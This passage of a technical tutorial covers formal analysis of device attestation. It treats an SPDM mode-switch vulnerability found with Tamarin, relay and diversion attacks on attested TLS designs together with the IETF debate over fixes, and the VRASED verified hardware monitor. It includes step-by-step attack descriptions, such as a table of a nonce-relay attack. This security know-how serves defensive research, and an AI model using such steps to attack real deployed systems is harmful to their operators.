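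None of the separate models could contain this run. The certificate-mode model had no rule for PSK_FINISH, and the symmetric-mode model had no rule for KEY_EXCHANGE. Their proofs were correct, but each assumed a device that supports only one mode.

Even with the complete model, Tamarin's automatic search didn't find the attack within four hours because it got stuck in other branches. The researchers found the counterexample while guiding the search by hand, so a search that times out is not evidence that a protocol is secure.

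Bluetooth has had a similar problem. In *Tamarin-based Analysis of Bluetooth Uncovers Two Practical Pairing Confusion Attacks*, Claverie, Avoine and colleagues modelled all of Bluetooth's key-agreement protocols and found two attacks that worked in practice. In both, one device uses the secure pairing mode while the other uses the legacy mode.

### Confirmation and severity

Cremers and colleagues confirmed the attack outside the model by trying it on libspdm, DMTF's reference implementation. In the code for an ordinary requester, they replaced the call that sends FINISH with the one that sends PSK_FINISH. The unmodified responder accepted the message. Versions of libspdm back to 1.0.0, from December 2021, had the flaw, as did a Rust implementation.

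According to MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-31127* (2023), it affects only responders that support both kinds of exchange and require mutual authentication. Requesters aren't affected. The 2024 paper and OSV's *CVE-2023-31127* (2023) rate the flaw's severity 9.0 out of 10, or "critical". MITRE's record lists 9.1, but both records give the same ratings for the individual factors, and the standard formula yields 9.0 from those ratings.

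The record is also inconsistent about versions. Its description places the flaw in versions "prior to version 2.3.1", but its list of affected software includes everything before 2.3.2. The list is right, since the researchers successfully attacked 2.3.1. A device therefore needs version 2.3.2 or later to avoid the flaw.

A more important disagreement is over whether the standard was at fault. According to MITRE's record, the standard doesn't contain the vulnerability, and the session hashes should not have matched. Cremers and colleagues maintain that versions 1.1 to 1.2.1 of the standard allow the attack. Their case seems stronger, because DMTF added a mode check to the next version.

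### The fix and its proof

The repair gives the responder a flag that records whether the session began with PSK_EXCHANGE. The responder then accepts PSK_FINISH only if the flag is set and FINISH only if it isn't. In the Tamarin model, each finish rule gets an extra condition on the flag, and with this change all the main properties hold. DMTF released a patch about two months after receiving the report.

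The flag doesn't distinguish certificates from pre-shared public keys, since both use KEY_EXCHANGE. Cremers and colleagues therefore recommend storing the exact mode. They point out that some devices may keep certificates from one connection to the next to save memory, and that SPDM identifies certificates and pre-shared public keys by the same kind of number. This could allow a mode switch between the two.

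The proof also assumes that pre-shared keys never leak. It covers the protocol's design, but not libspdm's code or vendor-defined requests. SPDM places few restrictions on these requests, and one that reuses the protocol's secrets could undo most of the guarantees.

Other weaknesses come from choices the standard leaves open. In the symmetric mode, the responder may omit its nonce, and then protection against replay can depend on the responder's two-byte share of the session number. If the responder picks that share at random, a replayed opening message has a 1 in 65,536 chance of producing an old session's keys again. SPDM also authenticates keys rather than devices, so if several valve controllers share one symmetric key, a correct HMAC doesn't show which of them computed it, much as in Version C.

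### How to model a protocol with several modes

The two analyses suggest a procedure for other standards:

1. Draw a state machine for each role. For every message, list all the states in which the standard permits the party to accept it, including those that the standard's own diagrams leave out. If the text is ambiguous, compare it with the code and ask the developers.
2. Turn each transition into its own rule. Let the modes share whatever a real device would share, such as stored keys and certificates. Include every field of every message in the transcripts, because a field that seems irrelevant in one mode may matter in another.
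3. Check that keys for different purposes can never be equal. The usual method is to include a label for the purpose when deriving each key.
4. Add helper lemmas where the search gets stuck. The SPDM model needed lemmas to cut off loops, to fix the order of events, to establish where keys and certificates came from, and to describe the structure of terms such as certificate hashes.
5. After finding an attack, write a narrow lemma that asks for that exact run. Tamarin can then reproduce the attack automatically, and the lemma provides a quick first test of any repair.

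SPDM 1.2 complicates the third step because it has no labels for the different modes. Keys from different modes differ only because their transcripts do. The symmetric mode's transcript contains a different request code, and the other two modes use different slot numbers, 255 for pre-shared public keys and 0 to 7 for certificates. These differences are so deep in the transcript that they were hard to use in Tamarin, so the researchers added labels to the keys in their model. They argued by hand for the step from the labelled keys to the real ones, and a reviewer should check that argument separately.

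Labels alone would not have prevented the mode switch. When PSK_FINISH arrived, the responder used the key it had already stored instead of deriving a new one, and a label helps only if the responder checks it at that point.

### Later versions and deployed devices

The 2024 proof applies to SPDM 1.2 with the fix. DMTF has since released two larger revisions, and nobody seems to have published a formal analysis of either.

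Version 1.3, which DMTF (2023) announced that May, includes the mode check. According to the change log in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), sessions with a pre-shared symmetric key also now start their key derivation from a different constant, which separates their keys from those of the other modes at the first step. Version 1.3 also added event notifications and support for several key pairs per device, but the model includes neither.

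Version 1.4, from May 2025, added algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers, including ML-KEM, which can replace the Diffie–Hellman exchange. With ML-KEM, the requester sends a public key and the responder uses it to send back a protected secret. The equations for *gᵃᵇ* don't describe this exchange, so extending the proof to version 1.4 will require a new model of that step.

Whether the fix has reached every device is harder to establish. DMTF's *libspdm* page lists NVIDIA's Linux driver and open-source firmware for Arm and UEFI systems among the software that can include the library, but not which release each product contains. Checking the version in a graphics driver may not help either, because the driver probably acts as the requester, while the flaw affects the responder, which runs in the graphics card's firmware. A buyer would have to ask the card's manufacturer which SPDM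 implementation that firmware uses, and whether it rejects a PSK_FINISH that follows a KEY_EXCHANGE.

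## Binding evidence to the connection: attested TLS

SPDM sets up its own encrypted sessions, but a device that reports over the internet is more likely to use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A TLS client checks the server's certificate, which shows who the server is but not what software it runs. Attested TLS adds evidence about the software. The hard part is ensuring that this evidence comes from the machine at the other end of the connection.

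### Genuine evidence from the wrong machine

Suppose an attacker puts a box on the network between the operator's server and valve1, a healthy controller. The server opens a TLS connection and the box answers it. When the server sends nonce *n*, the box opens a second connection to valve1, passes *n* on and returns valve1's evidence. If the server relies on evidence instead of an ordinary certificate, as several designs do, it detects nothing wrong. The authenticity lemma of Version B still holds, because valve1 signed evidence for *n*. But the server's connection ends at the box, which can read the operator's commands and send back false pressure readings.

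RA-TLS, Intel's design for attested TLS, was meant from the start to prevent such relays. It ties the evidence to the server's TLS key (*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security*, 2018).

Most later work concerns confidential computing, in which a processor shields a virtual machine (VM) from the company that owns the hardware. The client has a secret, such as a decryption key, and will send it only to a VM running approved software. The VM is the TLS server and the attester. Sardar (2025), in *Insights from Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, distinguishes three private keys on the server's side:

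- The attestation key signs evidence. The platform holds it, outside the VM.
- The TLS key signs the handshake. Software inside the VM holds it.
- The long-term key identifies the physical machine. A separate security chip holds it.

Evidence also has a field, the report data, that software in the VM can fill with any value. The attestation key signs this field along with the measurements, so most designs differ mainly in what they put there.

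### Before, during or after the handshake

Slightly simplified, a TLS 1.3 handshake has these messages:

| Message | Sender | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ClientHello | Client | A random number and *gˣ* |
| ServerHello | Server | A random number and *gʸ* |
| Certificate | Server | The server's public key and identity |
| CertificateVerify | Server | A signature on the messages so far |
| Finished | Server, then client | An HMAC of the messages so far |

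Both sides can compute *gˣʸ* after ServerHello, and they encrypt everything that follows.

In pre-handshake attestation, the VM obtains its evidence before any client connects. RA-TLS works this way and puts the evidence in a certificate that the VM signs itself. TLS needs no changes and the VM can reuse the evidence, but a client can't tell how old it is. *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) quotes Yaroslav Rosomakho's view that a short validity period may be good enough where there is a trustworthy clock.

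In intra-handshake attestation, also called early attestation, the client typically sends a nonce in ClientHello and the server returns fresh evidence with its Certificate message. The application gets a connection that is already attested, but may have to wait for it. Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems measured a median of 140 milliseconds to connect and obtain evidence on confidential VMs using AMD's SEV-SNP, and 1,020 milliseconds on those using Intel's TDX. Checking the TDX evidence took another 340 milliseconds. Opening a plain network connection to a neighbouring machine took less than 2 milliseconds, so an extra round trip for attestation hardly matters within a data centre, though it may between continents.

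In post-handshake attestation, the client completes an ordinary handshake and then requests evidence over the established connection. The client can request evidence again later, which matters for a device such as a valve controller that stays connected for months. The application has to wait to send its data until the first evidence passes verification.

### Three levels of binding

To state that evidence belongs to a connection, the analyst needs a value that identifies the connection. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, uses three:

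| Level | Value | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shared secret *gˣʸ* | The two key shares |
| 2 | The client's handshake traffic key | *gˣʸ* and all of ClientHello and ServerHello |
| 3 | The client's application traffic key | *gˣʸ* and every message up to the server's Finished |

Strictly, levels 2 and 3 use the traffic secrets from which TLS derives these keys. The property has the same form at each level:

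∀ *e*, *x*, *y*: Client(*e*, *x*) ∧ Server(*e*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

Client(*e*, *x*) means that the client associates evidence *e* with a connection whose value is *x*, and Server(*e*, *y*) means that the server associates the same evidence with value *y*. In the relay above, *x* comes from the connection between the operator's server and the box, and *y* comes from the connection between the box and valve1, so the values differ and the property fails.

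Level 3 implies level 2, and level 2 implies level 1, because key derivation in a symbolic model gives equal results only for equal inputs, and each level includes the inputs of the one before. Sardar argues that level 2 is too weak, because the client's handshake key protects only its Finished message. The application key protects the secret that the client wants to send.

The formula says nothing about forged evidence, for which no Server event exists. It therefore needs an authenticity property beside it.

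### Diversion attacks

In the first set of attacks, an attacker who controls the network diverts the connection to another machine, in the same data centre or a different one. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (AsiaCCS 2026), Sardar, Moustafa and Aura used ProVerif to analyse RA-TLS and an IETF draft for intra-handshake attestation. Both replace the server's ordinary certificate with evidence, so the client learns that a genuine platform is running the approved software, but not which machine it has reached. Version C had the same weakness, since it accepted a signature from any controller in the group.

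A presentation of the results by Sardar gives these verdicts, with an interoperable variant of RA-TLS standing for the pre-handshake designs:

| Goal | RA-TLS variant | IETF draft |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| The evidence is fresh | Fails | Holds |
| The client authenticates the server | Fails | Fails |
| Binding at levels 1, 2 and 3 | Fails | Fails |

The failure of authentication is awkward for the draft, because plain TLS already provides it. Adding attestation in this way takes a guarantee away.

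Sardar also tested five repairs to the draft. All five restored server authentication, but only one reached levels 1 and 2. In that version, the server signs the handshake with both its long-term key and its TLS key, and the evidence includes a value derived from the handshake secret, the first two messages and the client's nonce.

None of the repairs reached level 3, partly because of a circular dependency. The application key depends on every message up to the server's Finished, including the Certificate message that carries the evidence, so the evidence would have to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself.

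Whether diversion is harmful depends on why the client cares which machine it reaches. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a way to prove that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, argues that diversion is a threat only if it leads to a machine that someone can attack physically. That is reasonable for a cloud service whose machines are interchangeable, but it doesn't apply to valves, because a command meant for valve1 may be dangerous if it reaches valve2.

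### Relay attacks on seven binding mechanisms

A second paper, by Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet for the ESORICS 2026 conference, started from a model in which diversion no longer worked. It then tried seven ways of filling the report data. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list them along with the products and specifications that use them:

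| | Report data | Used in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | – |
| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | – |
| 3 | An early exporter value | – |
| 4 | The server's public TLS key | – |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | – |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Edgeless Systems Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's AI (updated specification) |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | Version 6 of the IETF draft |

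ProVerif found attacks on all seven. An earlier specification of Meta's AI system used the first mechanism. According to Sardar, the security firm Trail of Bits missed the problem in an extensive review that didn't use formal methods.

The attack on the first mechanism needs no stolen key. In a product that uses evidence instead of a certificate, it goes like this:

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
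| 1 | The client sends ClientHello with nonce *n* and *gˣ*, and the attacker intercepts it |
| 2 | The attacker opens its own connection to a genuine VM, using the same *n* but its own key share |
| 3 | The VM puts *n* in the report data and sends its evidence |
| 4 | The attacker forwards the evidence to the client and signs the client's handshake with a TLS key of its own |
| 5 | The client finds *n* in the evidence and sends its secret to the attacker |

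Nonces are public, so anyone can copy one into another connection. The evidence shows that a genuine VM responded to this client's nonce, but it doesn't identify the VM's TLS key or key share. Using a separate attestation nonce has the same problem.

Adding the server's public TLS key to the report data stops this version of the attack, because in step 4 the attacker would have to sign the client's handshake with the VM's private TLS key. The attack on the fourth mechanism therefore assumes that this key has leaked. An attacker who has it can forward the genuine evidence and produce the matching signature. Adding a nonce, as in the sixth mechanism, only forces the attacker to fetch new evidence from the VM for each connection. None of these attacks involves compromising the attestation key.

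The early exporter comes from TLS's own key derivation, which makes it look more promising, but it contains nothing from the server because both sides compute it from ClientHello alone. Without a pre-shared key, it contains nothing secret either.

### The public record

The researchers reported the problem to a vendor in October 2025. It became CVE-2026-33697 on 26 March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry concerns Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI. According to CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697*, it affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel hardware, and an attacker needs the TLS key. Other advisories followed:

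| Published in 2026 | Product | Problem | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | Contrast | Relay attacks | 7.4 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Evidence tied to the wrong session on Intel TDX | 9.1 |
| 16 August | Cocos AI | Evidence accepted with empty report data on AMD SEV-SNP | 9.1 |
| 24 August | Contrast | Policies miss some substituted software images | 9.0–10.0 |
| 3 September | Five Privasys components | Evidence not bound to the TLS session | 7.4 each |
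| 6 September | Privasys client library | Diversion; time-of-check to time-of-use gap | 7.4; 6.3 |

Sardar and colleagues count 14 published vulnerability entries against intra-handshake attestation, but that overstates the evidence against it. Three of the entries, including the CVE, describe the same flaw in Cocos AI. The entries with the highest severity scores are also weak evidence against the design, because accepting an empty field is a programming error, and a policy that overlooks a substituted image would be dangerous at whatever point in the connection attestation took place.

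The relay flaw changed what people build. The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its vulnerable code on 22 July, and the IETF draft was withdrawn a day later. Privasys archived its intra-handshake code in September and moved to post-handshake attestation. Cocos AI has published a plan to do the same. Sardar and colleagues still listed Contrast and Meta's AI as vulnerable in September.

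### How much a leaked key should count

Vendors and researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could get the TLS key. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697* says that exploitation requires physical access or an advanced side-channel attack. *TEE Anchor* concludes that, under its assumptions, the key can leak only through a physical attack. It also distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a nonce, from robust ones, which also bind session data such as the server's certificate. Sardar and colleagues reject the physical-access condition. Ordinary software inside the VM creates the TLS key, so a bug, careless provisioning or poor random numbers could expose it.

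At a March 2026 meeting of SEAT, the IETF working group for attested TLS, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considers a leak of this key rather than another. According to the IETF's minutes, *SEAT Working Group meeting*, Sardar answered that the analysis doesn't rule out other leaks, but this is the one that produces the attack. He added that a key can leak briefly, or while someone is installing it.

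The objection has some force, because an attacker who can read the TLS key from a VM's memory may also be able to read the client's secret there, and no binding would help. But the key might also leak only once, for example from a faulty provisioning system, and the attacker could then impersonate a VM that is otherwise sound. Plain TLS has the same weakness when a certificate's key leaks, so a customer who uses attestation as a second defence gets little from it in this case. A severity of 7.5 is defensible if the customer expects that defence, but probably too high if the VM protects its keys as it is supposed to.

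In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) accepts the finding but argues that the flaw is in one way of binding evidence to a connection and does not affect the hardware root of trust. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, a vendor that says its own architecture avoids the problem, but the scope he describes matches the attack, which never touches the attestation key.

### A new design for early attestation

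Several authors of the withdrawn draft have written a replacement. Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues (2026), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, bind evidence to both hello messages and the server's public TLS key. Slightly simplified:

*base* = HKDF(0, "attestation base", H(ClientHello, ServerHello))

*binder* = HKDF(*base*, "attestation", H(server's public TLS key))

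The VM puts the binder in its evidence, and the client computes the same value from its own connection. Sheffer and colleagues argue that no two connections have the same binder, because each side contributes new random values and a new key share each time.

Sardar and colleagues reply that this cannot prevent relays because the binder contains no shared secret. The new draft's argument seems stronger here, at least when the TLS software runs inside the VM. An attacker who answers the client's connection fails because the VM computes its binder from a different ServerHello. Secrecy plays no part, since he already knows that connection's secrets. If he instead copies both hello messages unchanged, the binders match, but he knows neither *x* nor *y*, so he can't compute *gˣʸ* or finish the handshake, even if he has the VM's TLS key.

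An independent design relies on similar reasoning. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's key share *gʸ* in the evidence, together with the type of key exchange and a label for the server's role. Because *gʸ* is public, the design needs no access to TLS secrets and no changes to the TLS library. However, it must establish that a connection inside the protected VM produced *gʸ*.

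The argument is much weaker if the TLS software runs outside the protected environment, because a compromised host could compute a binder for its own connection and submit it to the protected part for signing. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require the protected part to check that the binder matches the TLS key it holds. They also list conditions that the protocol cannot guarantee, including that the key never leaves the protected environment and that the TLS code is correct.

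None of this proves that the new binder is secure. The binder is not among the seven mechanisms that ProVerif found attacks on, and Sheffer and colleagues say that their design still needs formal validation.

### The post-handshake design and its missing proof

The rival proposal uses exported authenticators, an existing TLS feature that lets either side prove an identity after the handshake. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators*, have the client send a nonce *n* over the finished connection. The server then computes

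*k* = Exporter("attestationRD", *n*)

*report data* = H(server's public TLS key, *k*)

The exporter is a TLS function that derives values from the secrets of a completed handshake. The server sends the resulting evidence in a second Certificate message, then sends a signature made with its long-term key, and then an HMAC. The signature and the HMAC also depend on exporter values.

Suppose an attacker has the VM's TLS key and uses it to complete the client's handshake. He forwards *n* to the VM over a second connection, but the VM computes *k* from that connection's secrets. The client expects a different *k* and rejects the evidence.

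Sardar reported in April 2026 that there were no known attacks on this design. A completed proof would be stronger evidence of security, but nobody seems to have published one for the whole protocol. Jonathan Hoyland formally analysed exported authenticators in 2018, but his work didn't cover attestation. Sardar's slides for the March 2026 meeting still listed the formal analysis as unfinished, though he thanked Nathanael Ritz, another participant, for independently verifying the draft.

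Hoyland also pointed out that exported authenticators don't bind to each other, which matters for repeated attestation. If valve1 attests at noon and again at one o'clock, each report is tied to the TLS server, but nothing in the protocol shows that the same device produced both. Sardar expects run-time TPM measurements to solve this problem, but his ProVerif model can't test that because it represents the measurements as constants.

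Another risk is that an application uses the connection before attestation succeeds. At SEAT's meeting in November 2025, recorded in the IETF's *SEAT* (2025), Paul Wouters observed that no formal analysis seemed to address how to prevent this. Sardar requires the client to send no sensitive data until attestation succeeds. Rosomakho suggests a separate layer that blocks all application data until the evidence passes. For the valve, this layer would have to hold back commands, and a complete model would need an event for the first command and a lemma stating that it occurs only after acceptance.

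### What the working group has decided

Sardar found the attacks, wrote the comparison that favours post-handshake attestation and co-authored the post-handshake draft, so he has a stake in the outcome. But the two camps overlap, since four of the five people who wrote the new early-attestation draft also co-authored the post-handshake one. The ProVerif models are public, so others can check the attacks without relying on either side.

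Some participants have raised the possibility of combining the approaches. In November 2025, Giridhar Mandyam suggested that the group analyse a hybrid, including what a client can safely do before the later attestation arrives. In a message to the group's mailing list, *New Version Notification for draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation-00.txt*, Yuning asked both designs' authors to help confirm which uses need early attestation, post-handshake attestation or a hybrid. Sardar and colleagues ask what a hybrid would guarantee that post-handshake attestation alone would not. Sheffer and colleagues argue for keeping attestation inside TLS because applications need no new code and know the peer's state as soon as the connection opens.

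SEAT's charter also forbids changes to TLS's existing messages or key schedule, which rules out the earlier repair that reached level 2. The chairs judged the first version of the new early-attestation draft out of scope. A revision then moved the evidence into an extension and separated the binder from the key schedule, as Sheffer, Fossati and colleagues explain in *Early Attestation at SEAT, IETF-125*. Sardar argued in March that the draft still broke the charter's rule.

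The chairs decided to adopt a document on use cases first and judge the proposals against it. By late October 2026, according to the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page, that was the only document the group had adopted. Both protocol drafts, revised in September, were still individual submissions.

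## Verifying a device's hardware and software together: VRASED

The protocol proofs so far all assume that the attestation key stays secret and that the device measures its software correctly. VRASED, or "Verifiable Remote Attestation for Simple Embedded Devices", attempts to prove both for a small, cheap chip. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2019) write in *VRASED* that, to their knowledge, it was the first attestation design with a formally verified implementation. Software computes the evidence and extra hardware protects the key, so the proof has to cover both together.

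### The chip and the attacker

VRASED extends the MSP430, a 16-bit microcontroller from Texas Instruments found in utility meters, cars and household devices. The MSP430 can address 64 kilobytes of memory, of which 4 to 16 kilobytes are RAM, and it often runs programs without an operating system. VRASED's implementation uses OpenMSP430, an open-source version of the processor written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Suppose the valve controller uses this chip, with a proof checker simple enough to fit on it.

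The attacker controls all the device's ordinary software and can read or change any memory that the hardware does not protect. Malware can move around in memory to avoid measurement. It can also use direct memory access (DMA), in which a separate circuit reads or writes memory without going through the processor. The attacker cannot physically tamper with the chip.

While verifying VRASED, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues found a mistake in SMART, an earlier design with the same aims and a similar structure. The instruction to disable interrupts takes effect after a short delay, not at once as SMART's designers had assumed, and an interrupt during that delay could expose the secret key.

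### Computing the evidence

In Version B, the controller signed its evidence. VRASED uses an HMAC instead, made with a secret key *K* that the device shares with the attestation verifier. When nonce *n* arrives, the attestation routine computes

*k* = HMAC(*K*; *n*)

σ = HMAC(*k*; *M*)

where *M* is the content of the memory it measures. The attestation verifier knows what the approved software looks like, so it can compute the same σ and compare. It could also forge evidence, because it has *K*. A thief who copies the keys from the operator's server can therefore impersonate every controller, which would not be possible if the server held only public keys.

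The routine is short. It copies *K* into working memory, calls the HMAC function to compute *k*, and calls it again to compute σ. The proof refers to five regions of memory:

| Region | Content | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| *Code* | The attestation routine, in read-only memory (ROM) | CR |
| *Key* | The key *K*, also in ROM | KR |
| *Stack* | RAM reserved for the routine's working memory | XS |
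| *Output* | RAM that holds *n* at the start and σ at the end | MR |
| *Measured* | The memory that the routine measures | AR |

### Seven properties

De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues break secure attestation down into seven properties. An extended version of the paper, *Formally Verified Hardware/Software Co-Design for Remote Attestation* (2018), explains each one:

| Property | What it requires | What provides it |
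|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only the attestation routine can read *K* | Hardware monitor |
| No leakage | The routine leaves nothing derived from *K* where other software can read it, except σ | Monitor and compiler |
| Secure reset | A reset in the middle of the routine exposes nothing | Monitor and processor |
| Functional correctness | The routine always finishes and computes the right σ | Verified HMAC code |
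| Immutability | Nobody can change the routine | ROM |
| Atomicity | Nothing can interrupt the routine | Monitor |
| Controlled invocation | The routine runs from its first instruction to its last | Monitor |

Atomicity partly defends against malware that moves around in memory during measurement. If malware could interrupt the routine halfway through, it could copy itself from the unmeasured half of memory into the half already measured.

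Controlled invocation is necessary because even correct code can leak the key if malware runs only part of it. The routine contains instructions that copy *K*. If malware could change the destination address to *Output* and then jump straight to those instructions, part of the key would end up in memory that any program can read.

The hardware monitor is a small circuit beside the processor. It has seven input signals:

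- *PC*, the program counter, which is the address of the current instruction
- *irq*, which is 1 when an interrupt occurs
- *R* and *W*, which are 1 when the processor reads or writes memory, and *D*, the address it uses
- *DMA*, which is 1 when a DMA circuit accesses memory, and *DMAaddr*, the address it uses

The monitor has one output, *reset*. When this is 1, the processor restarts.

### The key-access rule as a state machine

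The formulas for VRASED use four operators of linear temporal logic (LTL). G means "at every step", X means "at the next step", F means "at some later step", and *a* U *b* means that *b* eventually happens and *a* holds until then.

The rule that protects the key is

G(¬(*PC* ∈ *Code*) ∧ *R* ∧ *D* ∈ *Key* → *reset*)

If the processor reads from an address that holds part of the key while executing an instruction outside the attestation routine, the monitor must reset the device in that same step.

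A machine with two states, Run and Reset, can enforce this. It starts in Run and moves to Reset when all three conditions on the left of the arrow hold. It returns to Run when *PC* is 0, which means the processor has finished restarting. The *reset* signal is 1 from the step when the machine enters Reset until the step when it leaves.

Suppose *Code* occupies addresses 40000 to 44499 and *Key* occupies 45000 to 45063. Here are six moments from one run of the valve controller, with only this rule in force:

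| Moment | *PC* | *R* | *D* | What happens | New state | *reset* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40012 | 1 | 45000 | The attestation routine copies the key | Run | 0 |
| 2 | 50200 | 1 | 9000 | The proof checker reads its own data | Run | 0 |
| 3 | 50310 | 0 | 45000 | The address lines hold a key address, but nothing reads it | Run | 0 |
| 4 | 50312 | 1 | 45000 | Malware reads the key | Reset | 1 |
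| 5 | 50312 | 0 | 0 | The processor is restarting | Reset | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The registers are clear and software starts again | Run | 0 |

At moment 4, the read still happens, but the monitor's restart clears the processor's registers before malware can use the value.

This works only if the reset is fast. A single MSP430 instruction can access memory more than once, so malware could use one instruction to copy part of the key to ordinary RAM. If the processor finished that instruction before restarting, that part of the key could still be in RAM afterwards. The LTL rule guarantees only that the *reset* signal is 1, and VRASED assumes that the processor then stops in time.

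### The complete set of rules

The monitor enforces ten rules, numbered 2 to 11 in the paper. Each formula below applies at every step, so the leading G is omitted. *First* and *last* are the addresses of the routine's first and last instructions.

| Rule | Formula | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ¬(*PC* ∈ *Code*) ∧ *R* ∧ *D* ∈ *Key* → *reset* | Other software can't read the key |
| 3 | ¬*reset* ∧ *PC* ∈ *Code* ∧ ¬(X *PC* ∈ *Code*) → *PC* = *last* ∨ X *reset* | The routine ends only at its last instruction |
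| 4 | ¬*reset* ∧ ¬(*PC* ∈ *Code*) ∧ X *PC* ∈ *Code* → X *PC* = *first* ∨ X *reset* | The routine starts only at its first instruction |
| 5 | *irq* ∧ *PC* ∈ *Code* → *reset* | No interrupts during the routine |
| 6 | ¬(*PC* ∈ *Code*) ∧ (*R* ∨ *W*) ∧ *D* ∈ *Stack* → *reset* | Other software can't use the reserved memory |
| 7 | *PC* ∈ *Code* ∧ *W* ∧ ¬(*D* ∈ *Stack*) ∧ ¬(*D* ∈ *Output*) → *reset* | The routine writes nowhere else |
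| 8 | *DMA* ∧ *DMAaddr* ∈ *Key* → *reset* | DMA can't read the key |
| 9 | *DMA* ∧ *DMAaddr* ∈ *Stack* → *reset* | DMA can't use the reserved memory |
| 10 | *PC* ∈ *Code* ∧ *DMA* → *reset* | No DMA during the routine |
| 11 | *reset* → (*reset* U *PC* = 0) ∨ G *reset* | A reset lasts until the processor has restarted |

Rule 5 avoids SMART's mistake of relying on software to disable interrupts in time, because any interrupt during the routine causes a reset. Software still has to disable interrupts first for the routine to finish. VRASED comes with a wrapper function that does this and sets up the reserved memory. The wrapper isn't part of the verified design and doesn't need to be, since a mistake in it can crash the application but can't expose the key.

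Rule 11 is needed because a restart takes several clock cycles, and if *reset* went back to 0 too early, pieces of the key might still be in the registers. The reserved RAM may keep its contents through a restart, but rules 6 and 9 prevent other software from reading it.

These rules limit what the device may do but never require it to do anything useful. A monitor that kept *reset* at 1 forever would satisfy all ten, even though the device would never run a program. The protocol model in which no honest answer passes the check has the same problem. The evidence that VRASED works comes from testing on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured, where a sample application completed attestation.

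### Checking the monitor

The researchers divided the monitor into parts, such as one for access to the key and one for DMA. They described each part as a state machine in both Verilog and the input language of NuSMV, a model checker. They then used NuSMV to check each machine against its rules and redesigned any part that failed.

They then joined the parts so that the device resets whenever any part triggers a reset. An extra reset can't violate a rule that requires one, so combining the parts was unlikely to break anything, but they checked the combination anyway. This time, instead of writing the NuSMV model by hand, they used a tool that Irfan, Cimatti and colleagues describe in *Verilog2SMV*, which automatically translates Verilog into a model-checking problem. A mistake in copying the design by hand therefore can't hide a flaw in the Verilog.

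NuSMV checked all ten rules on the complete monitor in 0.28 seconds with less than 14 megabytes of memory. The check was fast because the model contains only the monitor, which has few states, while the axioms describe the processor's signals.

### The verified HMAC

The HMAC function comes from HACL\*, a cryptographic library written in F\*, a language with a built-in proof system. The library's developers proved that the function computes standard HMAC-SHA256 on every input, never accesses memory it shouldn't, and never branches on a secret, which helps prevent timing leaks. A translator, which also has a published correctness proof, converts the F\* code to C.

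HACL\* doesn't erase its working memory when it finishes, because on larger computers the operating system keeps other programs out of that memory. The MSP430 may have no operating system, so VRASED reserves the *Stack* region and has the monitor guard it.

The F\* proof and the monitor's rules are in different logics. To connect them, the researchers hand-wrote the routine's correctness as an LTL formula. Under this formula, if the routine starts with *n* in *Output* and runs to its last instruction without a reset or an interrupt, while the code, key and measured memory stay the same, then *Output* holds the correct σ at the end.

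This formula deserves close review because it describes the whole routine, including copying the key and both HMAC calls, whereas the F\* proof covers only the HMAC function. The remaining code is only a few lines long, so the gap is small, but no tool checked that code.

### Soundness

The first of the two main theorems is that VRASED measures memory correctly. Writing KDF for the step that derives *k* from *K* and *n*, the formula is

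G(*PC* = *first* ∧ *Measured* = *M* ∧ *Output* = *n* ∧ (¬*reset* U *PC* = *last*) → F(*PC* = *last* ∧ *Output* = HMAC(KDF(*K*, *n*); *M*)))

If the routine starts while the measured memory contains *M* and reaches its last instruction without a reset, the result is the correct HMAC of *M*. The result therefore describes memory as it was when the routine started.

The correctness formula for the routine already gives this result if nothing changes while it runs. The code and the key can't change because they are in ROM, and rule 5 rules out interrupts. That leaves the measured memory, which could change in three ways:

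1. The processor could leave the routine early and run other software. Rule 3 prevents this.
2. The routine could overwrite the memory itself. Rule 7 allows it to write only to *Stack* and *Output*, which don't overlap with *Measured*.
3. A DMA circuit could write to the memory. Rule 10 prevents this.

The researchers wrote this argument as an implication between LTL formulas and had Spot, a program for reasoning about such formulas, check it.

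VRASED still leaves a gap between check and use. Ordinary software on the device receives the request and calls the routine, so malware could first restore the genuine proof checker, let the routine measure it, and then reinstall the doctored copy. A correct σ also doesn't show that the checker has ever run. APEX, a later extension of VRASED, addresses that second problem.

### Security

The second theorem is that an attacker can't forge evidence. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues state it as a game:

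1. The attacker may run the attestation routine as often as he likes and change the measured memory between runs.
2. He receives a random nonce *n*.
3. He answers with a memory content *M* and a value σ.
4. He wins if σ is the correct evidence for *M* and *n* but the device's memory didn't contain *M*.

For the valve, winning would mean producing good evidence for the certified checker while the controller holds a doctored one.

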